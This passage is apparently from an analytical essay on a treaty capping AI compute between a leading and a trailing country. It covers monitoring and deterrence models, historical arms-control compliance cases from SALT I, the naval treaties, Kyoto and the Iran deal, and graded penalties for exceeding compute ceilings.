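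Parity doesn't remove the problem either, because breaking the deal first may bring an advantage. With d at 0.2, no division is stable if a country's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher when it breaks the deal first than when its rival does. For example, if that chance were 65 percent when a country broke the deal first and 35 percent when its rival did, each government would want to go first. Quick detection would reduce this advantage. L would also have to worry that T, with its larger electricity supply and manufacturing base, might refuse to stop at 80 once L could no longer outbuild it.

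### Gradual cooperation when steps are permanent

L cannot easily take back the chips T has acquired. *Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 2002) models this kind of situation as a game in which two players can increase their cooperation but never reduce it. Cooperating more benefits the other player but leaves the player who does it worse off. If one player stops increasing its cooperation, the other can punish it only by stopping too.

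Neither player will move to full cooperation at once, because it would then have nothing left to withhold. Lockwood and Thomas mention disarmament as an example, since complex weapons can be hard to rebuild.

Suppose that for each unit of cooperation, a player loses 60 percent of what the other gains, and both value the next period 90 percent as much as the present one. On the best path they can sustain, they move a third of the way to full cooperation in the first period. Each later step is two thirds as large as the one before, so they are 56 percent of the way after two periods and 80 percent after four. They keep getting closer to full cooperation but never reach it.

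This example assumes that each unit's cost and benefit stay constant. If the net gain instead shrinks smoothly to zero near full cooperation, the players stop short of it by a definite margin, because the last increase would bring little joint benefit while each player would still save money by skipping it. In one of the paper's examples, players value the next period 80 percent as much as the present one, and cooperation levels off at 80 percent of the full level.

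The last step in a convergence schedule has the same weakness, because L has no further step to withhold once T reaches 80 units. Under the theory, steps should shrink over time, but growth of 50 percent a year makes them larger for most of the schedule.

The comparison is imperfect because the model assumes identical players who both make permanent concessions. Under the schedule, T keeps its chips permanently but can stop obeying the ceiling at any time. L therefore needs something it can withhold in response, which could be replacement chips. Chips become outdated within a few years, so T would depend on continued imports unless its own factories caught up.

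Such a reserve makes L's concessions partly reversible, and Lockwood and Thomas find that a small amount of reversibility helps. It increases the gain from cheating, since a cheater can also take back some of its past cooperation, but the more severe punishment it allows outweighs that gain. L could add some reversibility on its own side by sealing disconnected chips instead of destroying them. T would value a promise of parity less if that promise depended on American supplies.

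Imperfect inspections are a greater threat to this kind of cooperation. *Failure of gradualism under imperfect monitoring* (Guéron, 2015) shows that even a tiny amount of smooth random error in what players observe makes gradual, irreversible cooperation collapse completely. Errors in counting chips would not be tiny, since Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips in China ranges from about 3 units to 16. But governments have done better than the players in this model. The United States and Russia met New START's limits even though neither could observe the other's forces perfectly. They could also reverse many of their cuts by reloading warheads. Guéron's result is still a reason not to rely on withholding steps as the only punishment.

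### What it takes to deter a secret advance

Gan's model combines detection, punishment and cost. In its main case, a follower that secretly resumes research during a joint pause starts six months behind the leader. It closes about 11 percent of the remaining gap each month by learning from the leader, and needs 12 months to catch up. The leader's response window is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. If restarting took two months, the window would be 10 months.

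The leader has to detect the secret programme within that window. Gan measures monitoring by m, the average number of findings it would produce per month if the follower were cheating. The chance of at least one finding in a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw).

With the payoffs from the earlier example and equal shares of control, complying is worth 2.5 to the follower. A secret advance is worth 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if the leader finds out and the two return to racing. The follower complies if:

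e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0

This requires m × w to be at least 0.383. With a window (w) of 12 months, the monitoring rate (m) has to be about 0.032 per month, or one finding every 31 months on average. The leader would then have only a 32 percent chance of catching a secret advance in time. That is enough to deter the follower, because it would lose 1.5 if it failed and gain only 0.7 if it succeeded. But if the follower misjudged the odds and cheated anyway, it would succeed about two times in three. Reducing its chance of success to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring.

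Both countries must also be willing to pay. In the model, monitoring costs each of them 27 × m, and each gains 1.5 from the agreement compared with a race. Neither will pay for an m above 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056. An agreement is therefore possible only if:

0.383 / w ≤ 1.5 / 27

The window has to be at least 6.9 months. Even then, cooperation isn't guaranteed in the model, because both countries will race if each expects the other to.

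A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. That is more than the two countries would pay for, so the agreement can't start. If monitoring cost half as much, the minimum window would be about 3.4 months and the agreement could start. In Gan's setting, where compute doubles every six months during the pause, the model's equations imply that the agreement would last only about five months before the window became too short.

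The threat to restart must also be believable. If the two countries would share control equally, one that catches the other cheating gets 1.0 from racing and 0.6 from continuing to wait, so it restarts. A country that expected less than a third of the control in a race would gain more by waiting. If control followed compute, T would expect less than a third until it had 40 units, and until then L could break its promises without fearing much of a response. As T grew, its threats would become more credible and L would have more reason to keep its hold.

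Extreme danger can also undermine the threat to resume racing, because the fear of catastrophe that persuades governments to sign an agreement can make them afraid to enforce it. In Gan's simulations, a race from the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, so the leader would rather tolerate a violation than resume racing. Safety research gradually makes racing less dangerous, but with monitoring at its baseline price, the agreement is sustainable only from about month 6 to month 10.

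Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, without evidence for their values, so the model is more useful for showing which conditions matter than for predicting how long a treaty would last.

### What changes when the leader's compute stays flat

In Gan, countries pause AI research while their compute keeps growing. A convergence schedule holds L's compute flat and lets T's grow up to a ceiling, and it doesn't have to restrict research. The two approaches could be combined. Plan A, for example, includes a research pause from 2035 to 2040.

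Suppose the countries pause research during the schedule, and T is six months behind. Gan's equations can give the time T needs to catch up if its compute stays constant during the secret programme. If T learns nothing from L, it needs about 5.1 months divided by the square root of the ratio of its compute to L's. With equal compute, T needs less than six months because L made the same progress with less compute than it has now.

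| Year | T's ceiling | Catch-up time in months | Monitoring needed (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 10.1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 35 | 7.7 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 50 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 65 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 80 | 5.1 | 2.0 |

If L can restart immediately, it has as long to respond as T needs to catch up. At Gan's baseline price for monitoring, that time becomes too short when T reaches about 43 units, slightly more than halfway through the second year. Monitoring would have to be 26 percent cheaper to support parity at 80 units, but only 7 percent cheaper to support it at 50. If T learned from L, it would catch up faster in every case.

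The result that a shorter window requires more monitoring still holds, but here the window stops shrinking once T reaches the common level. At half the baseline price, monitoring would be affordable throughout the schedule and afterwards. Better algorithms could make the window shrink again, since they let the same chips do more research.

Flat compute also helps when the countries have equally capable AI. Any secret advance then puts the cheater ahead at once, so an agreement can work only if a small lead is not decisive. Suppose a lead becomes decisive when it equals the first six months of progress in a full-speed race. With growing compute, a cheater gains that lead in six months, which is too soon for the agreement to work at the baseline price. With flat compute, it takes about 7.2 months, just above the minimum the agreement needs.

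The countries could also agree to do equal amounts of safety research. In Gan's illustration, this reduces the chance of catastrophe under the agreement from 10 percent to 6.8 percent, which makes complying more valuable and cuts the minimum window from 6.9 months to 5.4. In the schedule, T could then grow to about 69 units instead of 43 at the baseline price.

A promise of parity gives T another reason to comply. In Gan's model, if L expects 60 percent of control both in a race and under the treaty, T has less to gain from the treaty, and the minimum window rises to 11.2 months. If the treaty instead promises equal shares, the value of complying for T rises from 2.14 to 2.5, and the minimum falls to about 7.2 months, within the 10.1 months available at the start of the schedule. But L's gain from the treaty falls from 1.62 to 1.26, so L will pay for less monitoring and has more reason to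 cheat. T would need about 9.5 months to respond to a breach by L.

If the treaty limits only compute, research remains legal and a country violates the treaty by having more hardware than allowed. By Gan's square-root rule, a country with 10 percent more compute than an otherwise equal rival would do research about 5 percent faster and need roughly ten years to gain a six-month lead. With 50 percent more compute, it would need 27 months, and with twice as much, a little over 14 months. These times assume that research otherwise proceeds at a steady pace, and they would be shorter if more capable AI sped up research. L would usually have time to investigate a small surplus but would need to detect a large one within months.

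## Setting the response if the trailing power overshoots

How L should respond to a surplus depends on its cause as well as its size. Suppose T's ceiling rises by 50 percent a year. At the end of the second year the ceiling is 45 units, but inspectors count 54. T is 9 units, or 20 percent, over the limit. Its lead over its own schedule, in years, is:

ln(54 / 45) / ln(1.5) = 0.45

That is about 5.4 months. L is ahead by 26 units instead of the planned 35.

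The count alone does not reveal why T has too much. A treaty could separate four cases, each with its own response.

| Case | Typical evidence | First response | If T does not correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting dispute | both sides know which chips exist but disagree on how much they count | joint tests, and no more chips of the disputed kind | a ruling by the inspectors, then removal |
| Growth ahead of schedule | T declared the chips, and a later ceiling will permit them | no new chips, and seals on the surplus | removal and a deduction |
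| Stock above the common level | T declared the chips, but no later ceiling will permit them | removal by a set date | L may add the same amount |
| Hidden breakout | undeclared sites, false records, blocked inspections, continuing growth | a halt to chip exports, and urgent inspections | L leaves its hold, then the treaty |

### Disagreements over the count

Nine units is 900,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's central estimate of the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad is slightly higher, so a disagreement over leases could produce the whole surplus. An error in the conversion factor could too. If each of T's chips were 20 percent faster than the agreed figure, a declared stock of 45 units would be 54.

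The United States and the Soviet Union handled many such disagreements in private. SALT I, their 1972 agreements on missiles and missile defences, created a Standing Consultative Commission where either side could question the other's compliance. According to a State Department report in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the Soviets asked in 1975 about 177 disused American launchers. The Americans replied with information showing that nobody could reactivate the launchers easily or quickly, and the discussion ended within months.

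Another complaint concerned the shelters that American crews put over missile silos during construction work. The United States insisted that these only kept out the weather, but it cut their size by almost half and later stopped using them, which allowed it to end the dispute without admitting a violation.

Other accusations depended on definitions. In the 1970s, Robinson's *Another SALT Violation Spotted* reported that Soviet launchers exceeded the permitted 1,618 if one counted silo-based SS-20 missiles. The State Department replied in 1979 that the SS-20 was an intermediate-range missile that could not reach the 48 contiguous states from its likely bases. Parties to a compute treaty should expect similar headlines about chips just below its definition of an AI processor.

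A false declaration is more serious. The London Treaty of 1930 required navies to report each new cruiser's displacement, dimensions and largest gun within a month of starting it and again within a month of completing it, according to the text at NavWeaps. It provided no inspections to check these figures. Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, says Japan's naval staff had already knowingly exceeded the 10,000-ton limit with the *Myoko* class of heavy cruisers. The first completed, *Nachi*, displaced about 11,250 tons.

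The four ships of the next class displaced about 11,350 tons each. Japan's allowance of 108,400 tons counted all eight ships at 10,000 tons each, so its heavy cruisers weighed roughly 10,000 tons more than the treaty total. At their real weight, they would have come to 79 percent of the American tonnage planned for 1935 instead of 72 percent.

Japan understated the *Mogami* class even more, reporting 8,500 tons for each of the four cruisers when they displaced about 11,000. The Division of Naval Intelligence's *Mogami Class* (1942), an American identification sheet, gives 8,500 tons as the official figure and 14,000 as an estimate. American analysts knew the declaration was wrong but seem to have overestimated the error. Naval Gazing acknowledges extensive cheating under the naval treaties but considers it unfair to call the treaties ineffective.

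Random tests could reveal that some chips are faster than their rated speed. If the trailing power reported the manufacturer's specification in good faith, it should only have to correct the count and remove the surplus. If records showed that it knew the chips were faster, the leader would have good reason to treat the case as a hidden breakout, even if every chip was at a declared site.

### Chips that arrive early

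Building ahead of schedule is a violation only if an interim ceiling is already in force. New START had no such ceiling in 2016, so Russia's warhead total could lawfully exceed the treaty's final limit that year. SALT I let the Soviet Union put more missile launchers on submarines if it dismantled older launchers. It had to start dismantling them by the time a new submarine began sea trials and finish within four months. In 1976, the Soviet Union fell behind on this dismantling and missed a deadline.

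By about 1 March 1976, the Soviets should have dismantled 51 launchers. The CIA's *Report of DCI SAL Steering Group on Soviet Dismantling and Destruction* (1976) found that they had finished dismantling only eight. Before the United States could raise the matter, the Soviets admitted that 41 were late and promised to finish by 1 June. They also accepted an American demand that no more submarines with replacement launchers begin sea trials until then.

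The State Department reported that the Soviets met both conditions, but the CIA's count was less favourable. By October, the Soviets should have finished dismantling 67 launchers. The CIA judged that month that at least 39 were fully dismantled, fewer than the 51 that Moscow had declared finished in June. At sites with another 20, the work was essentially complete, but crews had left some equipment behind.

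The State Department had a reason to present the record favourably, because the Senate was considering the next treaty, SALT II. But it also made a reasonable distinction between untidy sites and usable weapons, saying that none of the launchers could fire a missile or return to service quickly.

The freeze on sea trials probably helped because it delayed something the Soviets wanted. It was also short. A new submarine began trials in early June, and five began them between the spring and late October. In a compute schedule, L could similarly hold back T's next shipment of chips until T had dealt with the surplus.

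Iran corrected a smaller excess in 2016. The nuclear deal set a figure of 130 tonnes for its stock of heavy water, a material used in some reactors. In February the stock reached 130.9 tonnes and soon fell back, according to Newshub's *Iran 'briefly overstepped nuclear limit'* (2016). On 8 November inspectors measured 130.1 tonnes. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) reports what followed:

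- On 12 and 13 November, inspectors sealed 11 tonnes for export.
- On 19 November, Iran shipped them abroad.
- On 6 December, inspectors checked the shipment at its destination.

The process took 28 days. Iran sent away about a hundred times the excess, which left it room to keep producing. The head of the IAEA responded mildly, saying it was "important that such situations should be avoided in future" (JURIST, *IAEA*, 2016). *Iran once again exceeds a nuclear deal limit* (Murphy, 2016) called the figure a "soft limit".

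Three years later, in November, the IAEA (2019) measured a stock of 131.5 tonnes, only slightly more than before. By then the excess was deliberate. *Iran Moves Toward Breaching Nuclear Limits*, in Arms Control Today, reports that Iran had announced in May that it would no longer observe the limit, in response to the American withdrawal from the deal and renewed sanctions. A treaty therefore cannot classify overshoot by size alone, since an excess of about 1 percent was an oversight in the earlier year and a policy in 2019.

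If the ceiling will later rise enough to allow T's 9 surplus units, T could keep them under seal until then. SALT I's dismantling rules are a useful standard for such storage. They required that satellites be able to detect any attempt to reactivate a launcher, and that reactivating it not be much faster than building a new one. Sealed chips left in their racks would fail the second requirement, because T could break the seals and switch the chips on much faster than it could build new ones.

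Under both the Washington and London treaties, a navy first disabled a replaced ship and later sank it or broke it up. Disabling it included removing the guns, fire-control instruments and ammunition. T could likewise remove the networking equipment and power supplies from its surplus racks within days, then send the chips to a warehouse in a third country, as Iran sent its heavy water abroad.

### A surplus that no later ceiling will cover

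Suppose T has 88 units after both sides have reached the common level of 80. T has to remove 8 units, because its ceiling will not rise again and freezing its growth would leave it above that ceiling.

By Gan's square-root rule, a 10 percent surplus would take roughly ten years to produce a six-month research lead, so L has time to insist on an orderly removal. L could also add 8 units, but that would in practice raise the common level to 88, and T could then raise the limit whenever it liked by breaking it. Any permission for L to add compute should therefore be temporary and end when T removes its surplus.

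### Repaying the extra computing

Removing the extra chips returns T to its ceiling, but T has already had the use of them. The Kyoto Protocol addressed a similar problem with greenhouse gases. Under procedures published by the UNFCCC, the UN climate body, countries had 100 days after the expert review to buy allowances to cover any excess emissions before the final accounting. A country still over its limit would lose 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for every excess tonne, lose the right to sell allowances, and have three months to submit a plan for complying in future.

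Applied literally, this rule would cut T's next ceiling by 11.7 units (1.3 × 9), from 67.5 to 55.8. T could still keep all its surplus chips and add another 1.8 units.

The rule suits emissions because a country emits each tonne once, and emitting too much last year does not use up any of this year's allowance. A surplus chip, however, keeps computing until someone removes it. The extra computing therefore depends on how long T has the chips, and it can be measured in unit-years, where one unit-year is the work one unit can do in a year. The table compares the extra computing with a deduction of 11.7 units that lasts one year.

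| Time T has 9 surplus units | Extra computing | Share repaid by the fixed deduction | Repayment at 1.3 times the extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.5 unit-years | 260% | 5.9 unit-years |
| 1 year | 9 unit-years | 130% | 11.7 unit-years |
| 2 years | 18 unit-years | 65% | 23.4 unit-years |

The fixed deduction is too harsh on a short overshoot and too lenient on a long one. A better rule would make T remove the surplus first and then give up 1.3 times the extra computing it had done. After a six-month overshoot, T would stay 5.9 units below its normal ceiling for one year, or about 3 units below it for two. If T was already below its ceiling, the deduction would have to be subtracted from its actual stock, or T would lose nothing.

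A growth freeze can also offset the extra computing if it lasts long enough. If the ceiling rises smoothly by 50 percent a year, it reaches 54 after 5.4 months. By then T has done about 2.1 unit-years more computing than the schedule allowed, on top of whatever it gained before the count. The freeze would have to last about ten and a half months in total to cancel those 2.1 unit-years.

A deduction cannot undo a finished model or a research result, so L should press for quick sealing even when it is willing to negotiate the deduction.

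Kyoto's procedures might be too slow for a dispute over whether T has overshot. Examining a complaint, receiving the country's replies, holding a hearing and reaching a final decision could take about 35 weeks, or eight months, while T could catch up in about six months if it secretly resumed research halfway through the example schedule. Kyoto's expedited procedure, for disputes about eligibility to trade, took around 14 weeks. A compute treaty could require T to seal disputed chips at once and argue its case afterwards. If T won, its next ceiling could include extra units to make up for the lost computing.

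Kyoto had a similar rule for appeals. A country could appeal only if it had been denied due process, and the original decision stood during the appeal unless three quarters of the parties voted to overturn it (Climate Action Network, 2021). With only two parties, an independent panel would have to decide appeals instead.

The legal force of Kyoto's penalties was also uncertain. Article 18 required an amendment for binding consequences, but the parties adopted the 1.3 rule by a decision instead. A compute treaty should put its penalties in the main text, so that T cannot later argue that it never agreed to them.

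### Iran's path from a small excess to restored sanctions

A minor breach can grow when the main penalty is too severe to use early, as happened with Iran's uranium stockpile. On 1 July 2019 inspectors found 205.0 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, 1.1 percent above the 202.8-kilogram limit, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2019). The Iran Primer judged that summer's breaches reversible and too small to change much how soon Iran could make enough material for a bomb. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that the excesses shortened that time by about half a month.

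By June 2025 the stockpile was 48 times the limit and included more than 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, according to the UK government (2025). The deal had capped enrichment at 3.67 percent.

France, Germany and Britain tried other steps first. According to the German Federal Foreign Office's *E3 joint statement on Iran* (2025), they started the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020 and then held months of talks, and Iran rejected two offers in 2022. In July 2025 the three countries offered to postpone the return of UN sanctions if Iran resumed talks with the United States, complied with its inspection obligations and dealt with its highly enriched uranium. They began the 30-day process on 28 August, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, more than six years after the 1 percent excess.

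The restored sanctions did not bring inspectors back. Davenport (2025), in *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, reports that Iran said it would suspend a new arrangement with the IAEA in response. But Iran had already suspended inspections after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June, so the sanctions were not the only reason inspectors were absent. The Iranian Foreign Ministry called the return of sanctions illegal in its *Statement by the Foreign Ministry of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

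The Iran case is weak evidence that sanctions cannot enforce a limit, because the United States had left the deal more than a year before Iran exceeded the uranium limit. It better supports having penalties of different sizes, since the Europeans could not reasonably have restored every UN sanction over 2.2 kilograms of uranium, but a small automatic penalty might have been credible. The compute treaty should also specify what T may do if L breaks its hold. Otherwise T will choose its own response, as Iran did.

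Iran's excess was also open, since Iran announced its intentions and inspectors measured the stockpile for years. An open breakout gives L more time to respond than a hidden one, but it may show that T no longer fears the consequences.

### What each remedy would do

The table shows several remedies for the overshoot in the example, with the position once each remedy is in place but before any further growth.

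| Remedy | L | T | L's lead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned position | 80 | 45 | 35 | 125 |
| Freeze T's growth | 80 | 54 | 26 | 134 |
| Remove or seal T's surplus | 80 | 45 | 35 | 125 |
| Cut T by 1.3 times the surplus | 80 | 42.3 | 37.7 | 122.3 |
| Let L add enough to restore its lead | 89 | 54 | 35 | 143 |
| Let L add enough to restore the ratio | 96 | 54 | 42 | 150 |

Removing or sealing the surplus is the only remedy that exactly restores the planned position. Freezing T's growth is easier for T to accept, but it leaves L with a smaller lead than planned until the ceiling rises to T's level. A compensating cut deters overshooting better but gives T more reason to dispute the count.

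Releasing L from its hold does not require T's cooperation, so this option is useful if T refuses to remove anything. But it increases the world's compute, which is counterproductive if both governments want to slow AI development. The treaty would also have to specify whether L may restore its lead as measured in units or as a ratio, because restoring the ratio would let L add 16 units instead of 9.

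Under Article 21 of the London Treaty of 1930, any of the three countries bound by its cruiser, destroyer and submarine limits could exceed them if it believed that new construction by a power that had not accepted those limits, such as France or Italy, materially affected its security. It first had to tell the other two how much more tonnage it needed and why, and they could then make a proportionate increase in the same type of ship. The article did not deal with cheating by the three countries themselves.

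A compute treaty could use this clause if a third country built a large stock of compute. Suppose L decided in response that it needed 10 percent more and went from 80 units to 88. A proportionate increase would raise T's ceiling from 45 to 49.5. The ratio would stay the same, but L's lead would grow by 3.5 units.

The clause would work badly as a response to an overshoot by T. If L added 9 units because T had cheated, T's ceiling would rise in proportion, rewarding T for cheating. L could also invoke the clause on its own judgement, which might tempt it to exaggerate an outside threat. A release from the hold should therefore require a finding by inspectors, apply only to L, and end when T complies.

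Withdrawal is the last resort because it removes T's ceiling as well as L's. It can also be disputed. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate. He proposes a notice period of four months, which is shorter than in most of the 86 agreements in a study he cites. Even so, if T were at 54 units and growing by 50 percent a year, it would reach about 62 in those four months, so L would need permission to start preparing as soon as it gave notice.

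### Whether the leader could restart in time

The threat to leave the hold works only if L can add compute before T catches up. If T continues to grow by 50 percent a year from 54 units, it reaches 80 in 11.6 months, instead of the 17 months it would have taken without the overshoot.

The four-month construction record that Finke cites may be too optimistic for L, because the fastest schedule for a one-gigawatt site is 12 months. A gigawatt can power about a million H100s, or 10 units, so L would need roughly one such site to match T's 9 surplus units. If L started from nothing on the day of the count, the site would open just after T reached parity.

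During a hold on total performance, L's existing data centres would probably gain spare space and electricity gradually, because newer chips do more work per watt. If their owners kept that capacity, L could install more chips without waiting for new buildings. L could also halt exports to T and use the chips itself. T's ceiling was due to rise by 22.5 units in the third year, and if T had planned to import all of them, five months of those shipments would give L about 9 units.

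Chips from an earlier drawdown would be even quicker to use if L had sealed them instead of destroying them. But anything that helps L respond also helps it break out, so T would want inspectors to watch the spare halls and sealed chips. T would also want to know how quickly L could fill the halls or reconnect the chips.

A long pause could still damage L's suppliers, as the ten-year battleship halt damaged Britain's shipbuilders and armour makers. AI chip makers would keep more of their business than those firms did, because the hold permits replacement and T would also place orders. Even so, L's purchases might fall by more than four fifths in the first year. It might buy 20 replacement units under the hold, whereas without a treaty it would have added 128 units at the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year.

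Factories and construction crews would move to other work after such a fall, so L's restart time might lengthen as the hold continued. L could pay suppliers to keep some capacity ready, and the schedule could spread replacements evenly to avoid years without orders. L should also measure its restart time regularly. If that time grew from four months to twelve, L would need inspectors to detect an overshoot much earlier, or to accept that its threat to restart was mostly a bluff.

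### False alarms and excessive retaliation

Inspectors will sometimes report an overshoot that did not happen. Suppose T stays exactly at its ceiling of 45 units, and inspectors make 16 independent counts over four years. Each count has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3 units.

| Count that triggers an alarm | Chance of a false alarm in one count | Chance of at least one in 16 counts |
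|---|---|---|
| Above 48 | 16% | 94% |
| Above 51 | 2.3% | 31% |
| Above 54 | 0.1% | 2% |

If L treated every count above 48 as a breakout, it would almost certainly retaliate against an innocent T at some point. Even if L set the alarm at 51, most alarms would be false if breakouts were rare. For example, if there were a 5 percent chance of a breakout, and any breakout were large enough to always trigger the alarm, about six out of seven alarms would be false.

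The treaty could set 51 as the level that triggers an investigation and require stronger evidence for any penalty. The Kyoto Protocol's procedures similarly screened out trivial or unfounded complaints, normally within three weeks. T would still have to correct any confirmed surplus, however small, because otherwise it would treat 51 as its real ceiling.

Evidence from outside the inspections can mislead too. In 1975 American analysts examined signs that the Soviet Union might be blinding American satellites with something like a laser. They concluded that several large fires along broken gas pipelines were the cause. Press reports later called the events Soviet violations, and officials had to explain the fires in public. If Washington had retaliated as soon as it saw the data, it might have abandoned a working agreement because of an industrial accident.

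Private consultations gave both sides time to investigate before the accusations became public. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that confidentiality had made the exchanges rather candid, though it conflicted with the American preference for openness. The American government informed several congressional committees of any agreement reached. A compute treaty could keep its consultations confidential in the same way, but only for a limited time, because an administration that wanted to save the treaty could otherwise hide a serious violation from the public.

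Retaliation can also escalate when the two sides measure fairness differently. Suppose L answers the overshoot by restoring the planned ratio of 80 to 45, while T insists on keeping L's lead to the planned 35 units or less. L goes from 80 to 96 units, so T builds up to 61. L then goes to 108 and T to 73. After one more round, L has about 131 units and T has 96, though each government believes it is only correcting an imbalance. A fixed limit on L's response, such as one unit for each confirmed surplus unit, would prevent this spiral.

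Temporary penalties also need an end date. If L halted chip exports because it suspected a violation, the halt could lapse after 60 days unless inspectors confirmed the violation or T refused them access. Once the halt lapsed, T could buy the delayed chips without L having to agree that its suspicion was wrong.
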